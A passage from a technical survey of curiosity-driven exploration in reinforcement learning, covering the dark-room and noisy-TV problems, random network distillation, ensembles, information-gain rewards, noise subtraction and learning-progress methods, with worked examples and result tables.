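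Champion and colleagues illustrate the theory with Bob, who infers from his hunger signals whether his stomach is full and chooses between eating and sleeping. Bob is supposed to want to feel fed. If he didn't care about outcomes, he would look for whichever state gave the clearest signals, even if that state was hunger. In the three rooms, an agent that cared only about ambiguity would avoid the noise but would be indifferent between the dark room and an untried switch. Champion and colleagues suggest that such an agent's behavior may resemble the repetitive actions common in autism.

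Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing deep active inference*, found a similar problem in a neural-network agent. They built the agent in stages and tested five definitions of expected free energy and three ways of selecting actions on a task using images of simple shapes. Only the versions that maximized reward solved the task. A version that minimized expected free energy appeared to choose the action "down" every time, and its network for predicting the next state was confident only about that action. The corresponding reward maximizer kept moving left and right and solved the task.

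The two agents differed only in the information term. Champion and colleagues explain that the term, as they implemented it, favored a close match between the state the agent predicted and the state it inferred from the next image. By repeating one action, the agent learned to predict its results well and kept the mismatch small. Repeating "down" also gave the best average reward, zero, while the other actions had negative expected rewards. But this mismatch is the information gain, which a curious agent should make large. The agent instead behaved much as one minimizing the free energy of the future would. Champion and colleagues conclude that the right formulation of the information term for deep networks remains an open question.

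Pazem and colleagues ran into the dark-room problem when choosing their agent's preferences. The agent stores its experience as a graph and rewards itself for correct predictions. It has no task in an initial wandering phase, so they set its preferences to its own predictions, averaged over the actions it might take. The expected free energy of an action then becomes the divergence between the prediction for that action and the averaged prediction. An agent that minimized this would choose actions that made as little difference as possible, which Pazem and colleagues identify as the dark-room problem. They solved it by changing the sign of the parameter that converts expected free energy into action probabilities, so that the agent favors high values in this phase.

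The change gets the agent out of the dark room, but a high score only means that an action leads somewhere distinctive. Suppose one action leads to the dark room, one to the box room and one to the noise room, and the agent chooses each with equal probability. Each action then scores 1.58 bits, even if the agent has nothing left to learn in any of the rooms. The need for a change of sign also supports Millidge and colleagues' point that minimizing a quantity with "free energy" in its name doesn't guarantee exploration.

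### Making information the aim

Some critics would make information the aim from the outset. Daniel Little and Friedrich Sommer proposed in a 2013 commentary that an agent should maximize mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. William Phillips has defended a related theory, Coherent Infomax, in which he and Jim Kay propose that a neuron should transmit as much information as possible about its main inputs, while context helps determine which signals matter.

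Information gain is the mutual information between an observation and the facts an agent doesn't know. An agent that maximizes it therefore chooses the box room, and we don't need to assume that the agent expects daylight.

An agent that valued only mutual information, however, would go on looking for things to learn while it starved. Little and Sommer's proposal therefore has to add survival as a separate goal, whereas the free-energy account tries to derive curiosity from survival. Defenders of the free-energy account have come to describe it in terms closer to the critics'. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* describes expected free energy as a score that adds costs or constraints to expected information gain.

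The pigeons that gave up food for an early signal couldn't change the reward, so they were in the same position as the agent that the guard always sends left. If they had wanted information only to guide their actions, they should have taken the extra food. Their choice is some evidence that they valued information for its own sake, unless they simply enjoyed the anticipation.

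## Rewarding prediction error, and the noisy-TV problem

In reinforcement learning, a designer can add curiosity directly to the reward, without deriving it from a deeper principle, when a task gives too little reward of its own. An agent that starts by acting at random learns nothing until it earns a reward by chance, which can take a very long time. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure from guarded chambers, random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). Designers could reward progress towards the goal, but they would have to work out new rewards for every task.

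An agent can use its own prediction errors as a reward. It predicts what it will see next and sees the right answer one step later, so it can compute the reward at every step without help from a person. This takes little computation, since each step needs only one prediction and one comparison. In a nearly deterministic world, a large error is also a good sign that the agent has something to learn, which is why the surprise maximizer in the box room pressed all four switches.

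### Leaving out what the agent can't affect

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, applied this idea to agents that see the world through images. A neural network called a forward model predicts the agent's next observation from the current one and the chosen action. The simplest reward is the error in the predicted pixels. But an agent watching leaves move in a breeze could never predict where each leaf will be, so it would stay curious about them forever, even though they don't affect it. Pathak and colleagues therefore wanted the agent to predict only things it can control and things it can't control but that can affect it, such as a car that someone else is driving.

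Their agent learns which features of an image to keep. At each time step, it does the following:

1. A network converts the image before the action and the image after it into two short lists of numbers, called features.
2. An inverse model guesses from the two lists which action the agent took. Training improves the guess by adjusting the features as well as the inverse model.
3. The forward model predicts the second list from the first list and the action.
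4. The agent receives a reward proportional to the squared error of this prediction.

In symbols, the reward is

$$r_t^{\mathrm{i}} = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

where *φ(s)* is the list of features for an image, the hat marks the forward model's prediction, and η sets the size of the reward. Leaves move in the same way whatever the agent does, so they don't help the inverse model to guess the action, and training gives the features no reason to include them.

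The features may also leave out the car, because its movements don't reveal the agent's action either. That is a problem, since the car could run the agent over. Burda and colleagues warn in their large study of curiosity that the features may miss important things that the agent can't immediately affect.

### What curious agents achieved

Pathak and colleagues tested their agent in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, based on the video game Doom, where the only reward was for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps away by the shortest route, it learned to find the vest every time, whereas the same learning algorithm without curiosity never did. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in 66% of its runs, probably two out of three, since they ran each method three times. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels never succeeded from that distance.

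They also replaced 40% of the image with white noise. The agent with learned features still solved the 270-step maze, but the pixel-predicting agent, which had solved it without the noise, struggled. In Super Mario Bros., with no reward except curiosity, their agent got through more than 30% of the first level. It then reached a pit that it could cross only with an exact sequence of 15 to 20 key presses.

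Burda and colleagues extended the approach to 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and removed all task rewards. Agents with learned features scored higher than random players in 75% of the Atari games. Agents with features from a network with fixed random weights did so in 70%. In Super Mario Bros., an agent with random features discovered 11 levels. When a curious agent controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that the game software broke down. Curious agents also learned to stay alive, because dying sent them back to the beginning of the game, which they could already predict.

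These results were surprising in 2018, though scoring higher than a random player is a low bar, and in some games the curious agents did worse. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity tends to raise the score in many games because designers use new things to see to draw players forward. Curiosity may be less reliable in environments that nobody designed for exploration.

### A television in a maze

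The weakness of prediction-error rewards has been known for as long as the method. According to *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021), Schmidhuber published one paper in 1991 that used prediction errors directly as rewards and another that dealt with the trap this creates in random environments. He proposed rewarding errors that shrink over time. Pathak and colleagues credit the example of a television showing white noise to a 2010 paper of his. The problem is also called the "couch-potato" issue, a name that *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) attributes to Savinov and colleagues.

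Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment, again using a maze of nine rooms, with the agent starting in the room farthest from the goal. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it received 1 point for reaching the goal. An agent without curiosity did not find the goal in any trial. A curious agent, with either learned or random features, usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched the television to a random channel. Both kinds of curious agent learned far more slowly, but in some long runs they still came to reach the goal consistently. Burda and colleagues present these results as learning curves and give no summary figure for the delay.

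The reward from the television never runs out, just as in the noise room, so it can far outweigh the reward for learning. Suppose the screen has a single pixel, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step. The best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is always 0.25. An untried switch in the box room also gives an error of 0.25, but only on the first press if the agent remembers the reading. If each later reward counts 1% less than the one before, the four switches are worth about 1 in total, and the flickering pixel is worth 25. A neural network would need more than one press to learn a reading, so the switches would be worth somewhat more, but their total would still be limited.

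This calculation also suggests why some of the agents recovered. At the same discount, a goal worth 1 point that is 100 steps away is worth 0.37 now. If the intrinsic reward has a weight of 0.01, watching the pixel forever is worth 0.25, so an agent that knows the way should go to the goal. With a weight of 0.02, watching is worth twice as much, so the agent should stay. The television gives a higher reward at first, because the agent hasn't yet learned what an average channel looks like. Once it has, the reward settles at a lower level and the goal may be worth more, provided the agent has found it by then.

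### Noise that comes with a remote control

The learned features ignored the white noise in Pathak and colleagues' maze but failed with the television. Hou and colleagues distinguish noise already present in the environment from noise that an action triggers, which explains the difference. The white noise changed in the same way whatever the agent did, so it did not help the network guess the action. The television changed channel only when the agent switched it, so the new picture was the best clue to that action. To detect the change by comparing two images, the network must give different features to different pictures. The forward model then has to predict the features of a random picture, which is impossible.

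Pathak and colleagues fed their networks four frames at a time, so the features could in principle have recorded only that the picture had just changed, which is predictable. But training does not particularly favor this more compact solution. Random features are vulnerable to both kinds of noise because nothing removes it.

Noise that is the same everywhere adds the same expected reward everywhere, so it shouldn't make the agent prefer any place. The pixel-predicting agent struggled anyway, possibly because the errors worth pursuing were small compared with the noise. A television that always plays in one room is more of a problem for such an agent, because it makes that room more rewarding than the others.

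Noise can also arise in a game without an added television. Researchers often make Atari games less predictable with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) found that an agent rewarded for forward-prediction errors ended up going back and forth between two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. Because of sticky actions, the agent couldn't tell near the boundary whether one more step would take it into the next room, so crossing never became predictable. The researchers saw similar behavior in two other games.

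Mavor-Parker and colleagues found another natural trap in Bank Heist, where the player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks. Every time the car leaves or enters a maze, the banks reappear in random places. An agent with learned features kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also couldn't predict. It covered much less of the maze, but its score went up because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. The agent received no reward for these points, so the higher score was a coincidence and didn't reflect better exploration.

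An observation can be impossible for an agent to predict even if it isn't random. Burda and colleagues point out in the large study that a model that is too simple or lacks some of the necessary information creates the same trap. Mavor-Parker and colleagues imagine a curious warehouse robot that can't stop watching another robot because it doesn't understand what the other one is trying to do.

### Predicting a fixed network

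The paper that reported the two-room trap also proposed a way around it, called random network distillation. Its agent predicts something that has no randomness in it. One neural network, the target, has random weights that never change, and it converts each observation into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, learns to produce the same list from the same observation. The reward is the predictor's squared error:

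$$r_t^{\mathrm{i}} = \big\|\hat f(o_{t+1})-f(o_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

Here *f* is the target and the hat marks the predictor. The agent predicts the target's output for its current observation instead of predicting its next observation, and each observation has only one correct output. The predictor does well on observations similar to its training data and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its error measures novelty. Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and varying numbers of another digit, and its error on new images of that digit fell as it trained on more examples of it.

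"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" lists four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness, a model that is too limited or lacks information, and a training process that fails to find the best model. Only errors from too little data should attract a curious agent. The target is deterministic, so randomness causes no error, and a predictor built like the target can match it in principle. The method was therefore expected to avoid the noisy-TV problem. In the noise room, the reward should fall to nearly zero once the predictor has learned the target's output for all eight images, even though the agent still can't tell which image will come next.

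They compared the method with an agent that had no curiosity reward and with one rewarded for forward-prediction errors. The two curious agents were identical except for what they predicted. The table gives average scores at the end of training.

| Game | No curiosity reward | Forward-prediction error | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
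| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | -3 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the forward-prediction reward lowered the score compared with an agent without curiosity, while random network distillation more than tripled it. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. In Gravitar, Solaris and Pitfall!, random network distillation made little difference.

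The comparison is good evidence that the method resists the noise from sticky actions. But this noise is mild, because a player at a room boundary sees either the old room or the new one, and a predictor soon learns to predict both. Static is much more varied. Even a screen of 10 by 10 black or white pixels can show about 10<sup>30</sup> different pictures, so the agent will practically never see the same one twice. The reward then disappears only if the predictor's error also falls on static it has not seen before.

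*Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested random network distillation in a maze where the agent carried a television and could watch it at any time. The agent received its highest intrinsic reward when it watched the television, and it did no better at the task than an agent with no intrinsic reward.

### Counting visits

An older way to reward novelty is to count how often the agent has been in each state and give a bonus that falls with the count *n*, such as 1/*n* or 1/√*n*. This bonus doesn't involve prediction, but some kinds of noise can still keep it high. In the noise room, the agent has seen each of the eight images about 100 times after 800 steps, so a bonus of 1/√*n* is down to about 0.1 per step and still falling. But with the 10-by-10 screen of static, practically every picture is new, so the bonus stays at 1 for as long as the agent watches. Burda and colleagues note that when states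 are images, an agent visits most of them at most once. Pathak and colleagues say that the leaves in the breeze would trap a counting agent as well.

According to Mavor-Parker and colleagues, Raileanu and Rocktäschel found that agents that counted their visits to each state avoided noisy televisions reliably in simple grid worlds. When there are too many states to count, researchers use pseudo-counts, which estimate how familiar a state is from a model of past observations. A state the agent has never seen can then have a count above zero if it resembles states the agent has seen. Static should be less likely to trap such an agent if the model treats one screen of static as similar to the next.

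*Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* proposes features that achieve something like this. Training pushes the features of neighboring frames towards each other, so the features of random television pictures should converge to an average that is easy to predict. A likely drawback is that this training could also blur rapid changes that the agent should learn about.

States can also be rare because they are dangerous. Once agents with random network distillation had collected all the game rewards they could reliably get, they often began to play with hazards. In Montezuma's Revenge, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach, so they stay rare in an agent's experience and the exploration reward for them stays high.

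### Testing the methods that seemed safe

In 2022, Mavor-Parker and colleagues published a fuller version of their work, *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, which tested several methods against televisions that the agent could switch on. The methods included random network distillation, learned features and ensembles. In an ensemble, several forward models train on the same experience, and the agent is rewarded for how much their predictions differ. Ensembles should resist noise, because once every model has learned to predict the average picture, their predictions match, even when those predictions are wrong.

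Their first test used grid worlds of four and six rooms. One action, which otherwise did nothing, replaced about half of the agent's next observation with random numbers. They measured exploration by how many different states each agent visited, with five runs per method. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, they added an action that filled the next frame with random photographs, and the agents' only reward was curiosity.

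| Reward | Grid worlds with a television | Mario and Space Invaders with a television |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-prediction error in raw observations | Trapped | Trapped |
| Forward-prediction error in learned features | Not tested | Trapped |
| Random network distillation | Trapped | Trapped |
| Disagreement in an ensemble | Kept exploring | Trapped |

All of these methods except raw prediction error had seemed to offer some protection. Ensembles did even worse in Mario when random pixels replaced the photographs. Mavor-Parker and colleagues think random network distillation and ensembles fail when a trap contains too many new states, as the 10-by-10 screen example also suggests, but they call for more work on the causes. Hou and colleagues say agents rewarded for uncertainty eventually escape, but only after noise has dominated their early exploration. An agent can therefore look trapped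 in a short experiment and recover in a longer one.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues ran these tests to promote their own method, which subtracts the noise an agent expects from its prediction error and which kept exploring in both settings. They tuned each competing method individually in the grid worlds, with and without the television, which makes the comparison there fairer. But the televisions were extreme, since a single action could replace the whole screen. With the natural noise in Bank Heist, the agent with learned features got stuck. Most of the other methods were relatively unaffected, though none of them explored very well. In slides for a 2022 conference talk, Mavor-Parker and colleagues leave the question of how often noisy televisions occur in real applications to future research.

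## Rewarding information gain or learning progress instead of surprise

An agent can measure how wrong its prediction was, but the size of the error doesn't tell it the cause. Mavor-Parker and colleagues use a formula from statistics that separates three causes:

$$\text{average squared error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error that would remain on average if the agent trained its model many times, each time on fresh data. Variance is how much the model's predictions depend on the particular data it was trained on. A curious agent should look for variance, but it observes only the total error.

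Designers have tried to get around this by estimating how much the agent will learn, by estimating the noise and subtracting it, or by checking whether the error shrinks with practice.

### Agents that want only knowledge

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, define an agent whose only goal is to find out how its world works. It begins with a set of hypotheses and a probability for each. In the version they focus on, the hypotheses cover every environment a computer could simulate, including random ones, and simpler environments get higher probabilities. After each observation the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and its reward is the KL divergence between its new beliefs and its old ones. Researchers often call this divergence Bayesian surprise, and its expected value before the observation is the information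 gain.

Orseau earlier proposed agents that maximize the entropy of what they will observe, which amounts to seeking surprise. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both these agents and those that maximize information gain eventually act optimally in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. In random environments, noise distracts the entropy seekers from learning which environment they are in, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also notes.

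A demonstration in *AIXIjs* (2017) puts a tile that emits random observations next to the agent's starting position in a grid world. Two agents with surprise-like rewards stopped exploring and watched the tile. A third agent, with the information-gain reward, ignored it and explored normally.

Orseau and colleagues show that their agent doesn't count noise as information and learns to predict the results of actions it never takes. It also avoids traps it couldn't escape. A dark room whose door locked behind the agent would be such a trap, because the agent could no longer learn anything outside it.

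This agent chooses the box room over the noise room because it already knows the noise room's odds. If it instead considered every possible set of odds for the eight images equally likely, it would expect to learn 3.7 bits about them in ten steps, almost as much as the 4 bits in the box room. If it had to choose one room for twelve steps or more, it would choose the noise room. An agent that could move freely would press the four switches first, because each gives 1 bit and the first look at the screen gives only 0.52. It would then watch the screen, but its reward would keep falling. The eleventh look gives 0.25 bits and the thousandth about 0.005, so the agent would leave for anything new.

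### How to measure a change of mind

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, ask what agents would do if they maximized their intrinsic rewards perfectly, which sets aside failures of training. In one of their examples, a machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must permanently choose one of two modes. In the first, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes blank. In the second, the display stays on and shows random colors. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes.

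An agent that seeks surprise chooses the random colors no matter how it discounts later rewards. An agent that seeks information gain asks about the alarm if it discounts later rewards at all. Without a discount it is indifferent, because listening for long enough also makes it almost certain whether the alarm will ever ring. Ten silent checks lower the chance of that from 50% to about 0.1% under the probabilities Viteri and colleagues use. Both modes therefore yield 2 bits in total.

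They also show that rewarding changes in belief isn't enough, because it matters how the designer measures them. Suppose there are four unknown bits and the agent considers all sixteen combinations equally likely. One option reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals only three, one at a time. If the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the sixteen probabilities, the first option gives 1.875 and the second gives 1 for each bit, or 3 in total, so the agent prefers the second option even though it learns less. Information gain gives 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second, because it adds up to the total fall in the agent's uncertainty however many steps the learning takes.

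### Estimating information gain with neural networks

A neural network can have millions of weights, so no practical agent can keep exact probabilities for all their possible values. In 2022, Kawahara and colleagues approximated the exact reward by giving every weight a bell-shaped distribution instead of a single value. Their agent's reward is the divergence between these distributions before and after it trains on a new observation. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024) point out in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* that this takes a lot of computation. Networks usually train on batches of observations, and each batch yields only one reward, which doesn't show which observation taught the agent something. Hou and colleagues also consider such methods hard to scale to images and robots.

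Ensemble disagreement is cheaper to compute. The reward is the variance of the models' predictions:

$$r_t^{\mathrm{i}} = \mathrm{Var}_k\big[f_k(o_t,a_t)\big]$$

where *f<sub>k</sub>* is the prediction of the *k*th model. Suppose that each model of the bent coin has its own guess about the bias, and that the guesses are distributed exactly as the agent's beliefs should be. The variance of the predicted chance of heads is then 0.083 before the first flip, 0.056 before the second and 0.042 before the third, and it shrinks towards zero as the agent learns the bias. For an untried switch, half of the models predict 0 and half predict 1, so the variance is 0.25, and it vanishes after one press. In the noise room all the models agree on the odds and the reward is zero.

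The models in a real ensemble can agree too soon. If each one simply fits the data, a single coin flip that lands heads makes them all predict heads with certainty, and the reward disappears even though the agent has learned almost nothing about the coin. Designers rely on the models' different starting weights to prevent this, but these differences aren't guaranteed to match what the agent still has to learn.

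The opposite error is worse for an agent near a television. Suppose the models train on different samples of the agent's experience, and each new value of a flickering pixel moves a model's prediction a tenth of the way towards that value. The predictions then keep jittering around 0.5, with a variance of about 0.013. If each reward counts 1% less than the one before, the jitter is worth 1.3 in total and the four switches about 1, so the agent watches the pixel. Gradually lowering the learning rate would remove the jitter, but the models would then learn new things slowly.

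This may help explain why agents using ensembles escaped the television in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' grid worlds but not in Mario. The same applies to a reward based on changes in the weights, because random pictures keep changing the weights of any network that trains at a fixed rate.

### A curiosity reward from the free-energy principle

Another estimate that takes little compute measures the change in an agent's belief about a hidden state instead of about the network's weights. A 2022 paper by Mazzaglia and colleagues called this kind of reward latent Bayesian surprise. Tinker and colleagues derive a version of it from expected free energy by keeping the information term and replacing the agent's preferences with the task reward.

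At each step, their agent's forward model makes two guesses about the hidden state *z*. The prior guess *p(z)* uses only the model's memory and the last action, and the posterior guess *q(z)* also uses the new observation. The reward is the divergence between them:

$$r_t^{\mathrm{i}} = \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_{t+1})\,\|\,p(z_{t+1})\big]$$

with a maximum of 1. Every step gets its own reward at little extra cost. The same divergence also appears in ordinary free energy, where it counts against the model, so training the model makes it smaller while the policy looks for situations that make it larger.

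Tinker and colleagues expect this reward to ignore noise because the prior guess can already allow for the randomness, in which case the observation adds nothing. Their training method makes this plausible, because the hidden state has to help predict the next observation and the training penalizes every difference between the two guesses. If a wall changes color at random at every step, its present color doesn't help to predict the next one, so recording it would incur the penalty without improving the prediction.

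If a random picture stayed on the screen for several steps, however, the model could predict the next observation better by recording the picture, and the penalty for doing so has a weight of only 0.03. Each new picture would then change the agent's belief about the hidden state and earn a reward. So the method may ignore static but still reward the agent for watching a television whose channel keeps changing.

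They tested it with a simulated duck in T-shaped mazes. The duck saw 8-by-8-pixel images with a channel for distance. In one maze, the nearby left exit always gave a reward of 1. The right exit was farther away, behind an obstacle, and gave either 0 or 10 with equal probability, so it was worth 5 on average. In some runs, the walls near the left exit changed color at random at every step, to see whether noise would draw the duck to the worse exit. They trained 360 agents of each of six kinds for 500 episodes each, and counted how often each kind took the better exit in the last ten.

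Without noise, agents with no intrinsic reward did worst, and the best agents combined either kind of curiosity with a reward for varying their actions. With noise, agents with a prediction-error reward did significantly worse, while agents with the hidden-state reward held up much better. A second experiment moved agents from a small maze to larger ones and put the reward in a different place each time. The experiments are good evidence that the method can ignore noise of this simple kind. But the colors changed at every step regardless of what the duck did, and none of its actions produced noise.

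### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues' aleatoric mapping agents leave information gain aside and estimate the noise. Their forward model has two outputs. One predicts the next observation, and the other predicts the variance of each pixel around that prediction. The reward is the prediction error minus the predicted variance:

$$r_t^{\mathrm{i}} = \sum_j \Big[(o_{t+1,j}-\hat\mu_j)^2 - \eta\,\hat\sigma_j^2\Big]$$

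where *j* runs over the pixels, the hats mark predictions, and η sets how heavily the noise counts. The model learns both outputs together by minimizing

$$\sum_j \left[\frac{(o_{t+1,j}-\hat\mu_j)^2}{\hat\sigma_j^2} + \lambda \log \hat\sigma_j^2\right]$$

The network can reduce the first term by predicting a high variance, but this raises the second term by an amount that depends on λ, which the designer chooses. For a pixel whose average squared error is *e*², the sum is lowest when the predicted variance is *e*²/λ. On pure noise, the average reward should therefore be *e*²(1 − η/λ).

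When λ and η both equal 1, the agent gets no reward for noise. For the video games, Mavor-Parker and colleagues set η to 2, so the agent gets a penalty for noise as large as the reward it would have got from the raw prediction error. The table shows the results of varying the settings, measured by the greatest distance the agent reached in Mario and the number of new states it found in the grid worlds.

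| Environment | λ | η | Noise reward in theory, as a share of the error | Result without television | Result with television |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 1 | 2 | -1 | 616 | 715 |
| Mario | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 568 | 516 |
| Mario | 10 | 2 | 0.8 | 1,092 | 451 |
| Grid world | 0.1 | 1 | -9 | 100 | 92 |
| Grid world | 1 | 1 | 0 | 85 | 5 |
| Grid world | 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 44 | 3 |

In Mario the results follow the theory fairly well. The television did the most damage when most of the noise reward remained. In the grid worlds an agent with λ = 1 should have ignored the television, but it got trapped. Mavor-Parker and colleagues think the network tended not to predict uncertainty there because grid observations contain so little. They cut the penalty for predicting uncertainty to a tenth, and then had to raise negative rewards to zero to make up for noise estimates that were too high. A designer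 who doesn't know in advance how much noise there is would have trouble choosing these numbers, so Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest estimating λ from experience.

The method also avoided the trap in Bank Heist, the game in which the banks reappear at random when the car leaves or enters a maze. Some of these agents found that the police don't chase a car that robs no banks, and used this to drive around freely. Of five runs, two explored well, two explored extremely well, and in one the agent gave up exploring.

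### When ignorance looks like noise

The variance output learns the size of the errors but not their cause. An agent that has never pressed a switch should predict 0.5, and its squared error will be 0.25 whichever reading appears. The correct forecast of that error is also 0.25, so subtracting it leaves no reward, although the agent has one bit to learn.

The agent earns a reward for a new switch only if its variance output still underestimates its errors. Suppose the network treats the four switches as alike. After failing to predict the first two readings, it may treat the other two switches as noisy and predict a variance of 0.25 for them, so the agent earns no reward for pressing them. The agent presses all four if the network learns to predict the readings faster than it learns the size of its errors.

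With the bent coin, the squared error of the first flip is 0.25, and 0.167 of it would remain on average if the agent knew the bias. The other 0.083 is the variance of the ideal ensemble's predictions. But the agent can calculate the 0.167 only by considering what it would predict for each possible bias, and a network that outputs one mean and one variance doesn't do this. The network can learn the variance from experience, but by then it will have learned most of what it can learn from the coin.

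Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that a clean subtraction is not guaranteed, and that variance estimates may be unreliable for observations unlike the training data, the kind a curious agent looks for.

Their method grew out of Angela Yu and Peter Dayan's theory that acetylcholine, a chemical messenger in the brain, signals uncertainty that an animal expects. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that it signals only the irreducible part of that uncertainty, and propose a test in which a mouse runs along a virtual corridor. At one place the mouse jumps to a random position, and at another it always jumps to the same one. If they are right, acetylcholine should stay high at the random place however often the mouse goes there. If it signals reducible uncertainty instead, it should fall at both places as the mouse keeps visiting them.

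### Rewarding progress

In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent when its prediction errors shrink over time, and he later described this idea in terms of compression. A model that gives an observation the probability *p* can store it in about −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, so the total surprise of an agent's history is the length of the file needed to store it. When the model improves, the file gets shorter, and the agent's reward is the number of bits saved. As Viteri and colleagues explain, the old and new models must both encode the same history.

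Suppose an agent in the noise room wrongly believes that one image comes up half the time and the other seven share the rest. A typical record of 100 images then takes 346 bits to encode. After the agent learns the true odds, the same record takes 300 bits, so the agent earns a reward of 46 bits. Each new image still takes 3 bits, but the agent can't shorten the record any further and earns nothing more.

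An agent's earlier and later errors have to be compared on the same kind of input. Otherwise, the agent could watch the noise for a while and then walk into the dark room. Its surprise would fall from 3 bits to 0, so it would earn a reward without learning anything, and it could repeat this indefinitely.

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner addressed this problem in an experiment with a robot dog, which they put on a baby's play mat with toys it could bite or hit. The robot sorted its experience into regions of similar situations, tracked its prediction errors in each one, and mostly chose actions from the region where the errors were falling fastest. It went from moving at random to biting the toy it could bite and hitting the one it could hit, although its designers had given it no reward for doing either.

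Learning progress and information gain are related but not the same. The table compares them for the bent coin, along with the reward that an ideal ensemble or perfect noise subtraction would give. Learning progress here is how much one flip lowers the expected surprise of the next.

| Flip | Information gain | Ideal ensemble, or error minus noise (squared error) | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
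| 1st | 0.28 bits | 0.083 | 0.08 bits |
| 2nd | 0.20 bits | 0.056 | 0.04 bits |
| 3rd | 0.15 bits | 0.042 | 0.03 bits |
| 10th | 0.06 bits | 0.015 | 0.005 bits |
| All flips, however many | No limit | No limit | 0.28 bits |

Information gain counts every refinement of the agent's estimate of the bias. Total learning progress has a limit, because the agent's predictions can only improve until the irreducible surprise is all that remains. For repeated draws of this kind, that limit equals the information gain from the first draw. In a noise room with unknown odds, the limit is 0.52 bits, while each switch in the box room offers 1 bit. An agent rewarded for learning progress would therefore choose the box room no matter how long it had to stay, unlike the agent rewarded for information gain.

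An agent that compares errors as they occur would need more presses, though, because it can't detect that its predictions have improved until it presses the same switch again and the reading doesn't surprise it. Learning all four readings and collecting the reward takes eight presses instead of four, and nothing in the reward encourages the first press of a new switch. An agent that goes back over its stored history, as in Schmidhuber's version, avoids the delay.

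### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues turned learning progress into a reward for agents that see images. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), uses two networks. The dynamics model predicts the next observation, and the error model predicts how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest round of training. The agent repeats these steps:

1. It acts, sees the next observation, and calculates the logarithm of the dynamics model's mean squared error.
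2. It stores the transition in one memory, and the logarithm of the error in a short queue that holds only recent errors.
3. The error model estimates, for the same observation and action, the logarithm of the error that the previous dynamics model would have made.
4. The reward is this estimate minus the logarithm of the actual error.
5. At regular intervals, the dynamics model trains on the stored transitions and the error model trains on the queue.

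In symbols,

$$r_t^{\mathrm{i}} = g(o_t,a_t) - \log \mathrm{MSE}\big(o_{t+1}, f(o_t,a_t)\big)$$

where *f* is the dynamics model and *g* the error model. The agent receives no intrinsic reward until the queue is full.

When the agent watches noise, training doesn't reduce the dynamics model's errors. The error model learns their typical size, so the reward averages zero, although it can be above or below zero on a single step. If training cuts the error for a switch to a tenth, the reward for the next press is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3.

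Because of the logarithm, the reward depends on the ratio between the errors, not their size. An agent earns as much for reducing an error from 0.0002 to 0.0001 as from 0.2 to 0.1. It might therefore earn rewards in the dark room for a while, as its network's nearly perfect predictions of blackness improved further.

It would be simpler to compare the dynamics model's error on each observation with that of one old copy, but Hou and colleagues argue with a theorem that this can give a negative reward even when the agent has gained information, while a comparison with the average error can't. They prove that the reward is never smaller than a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that when one is zero so is the other, with some conditions on the model. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but their proof gives only a lower bound, which doesn't rule out a larger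 reward for a smaller gain. The proof also assumes independent, bell-shaped errors and averages over all the weights the agent considers possible, while the actual method averages the recent errors of one network.

### How well it worked

One of Hou and colleagues' tests used pairs of handwritten digits. The same image always followed a 0, while a random digit from 2 to 9 followed a 1. LPM's reward fell to zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 training steps. Noise subtraction took about 400 steps, and until then it gave more reward for the random pairs, so an agent would have preferred them. A third method, EDT, rewards observations unlike those the agent remembers from the same episode. It kept giving more reward for the random pairs.

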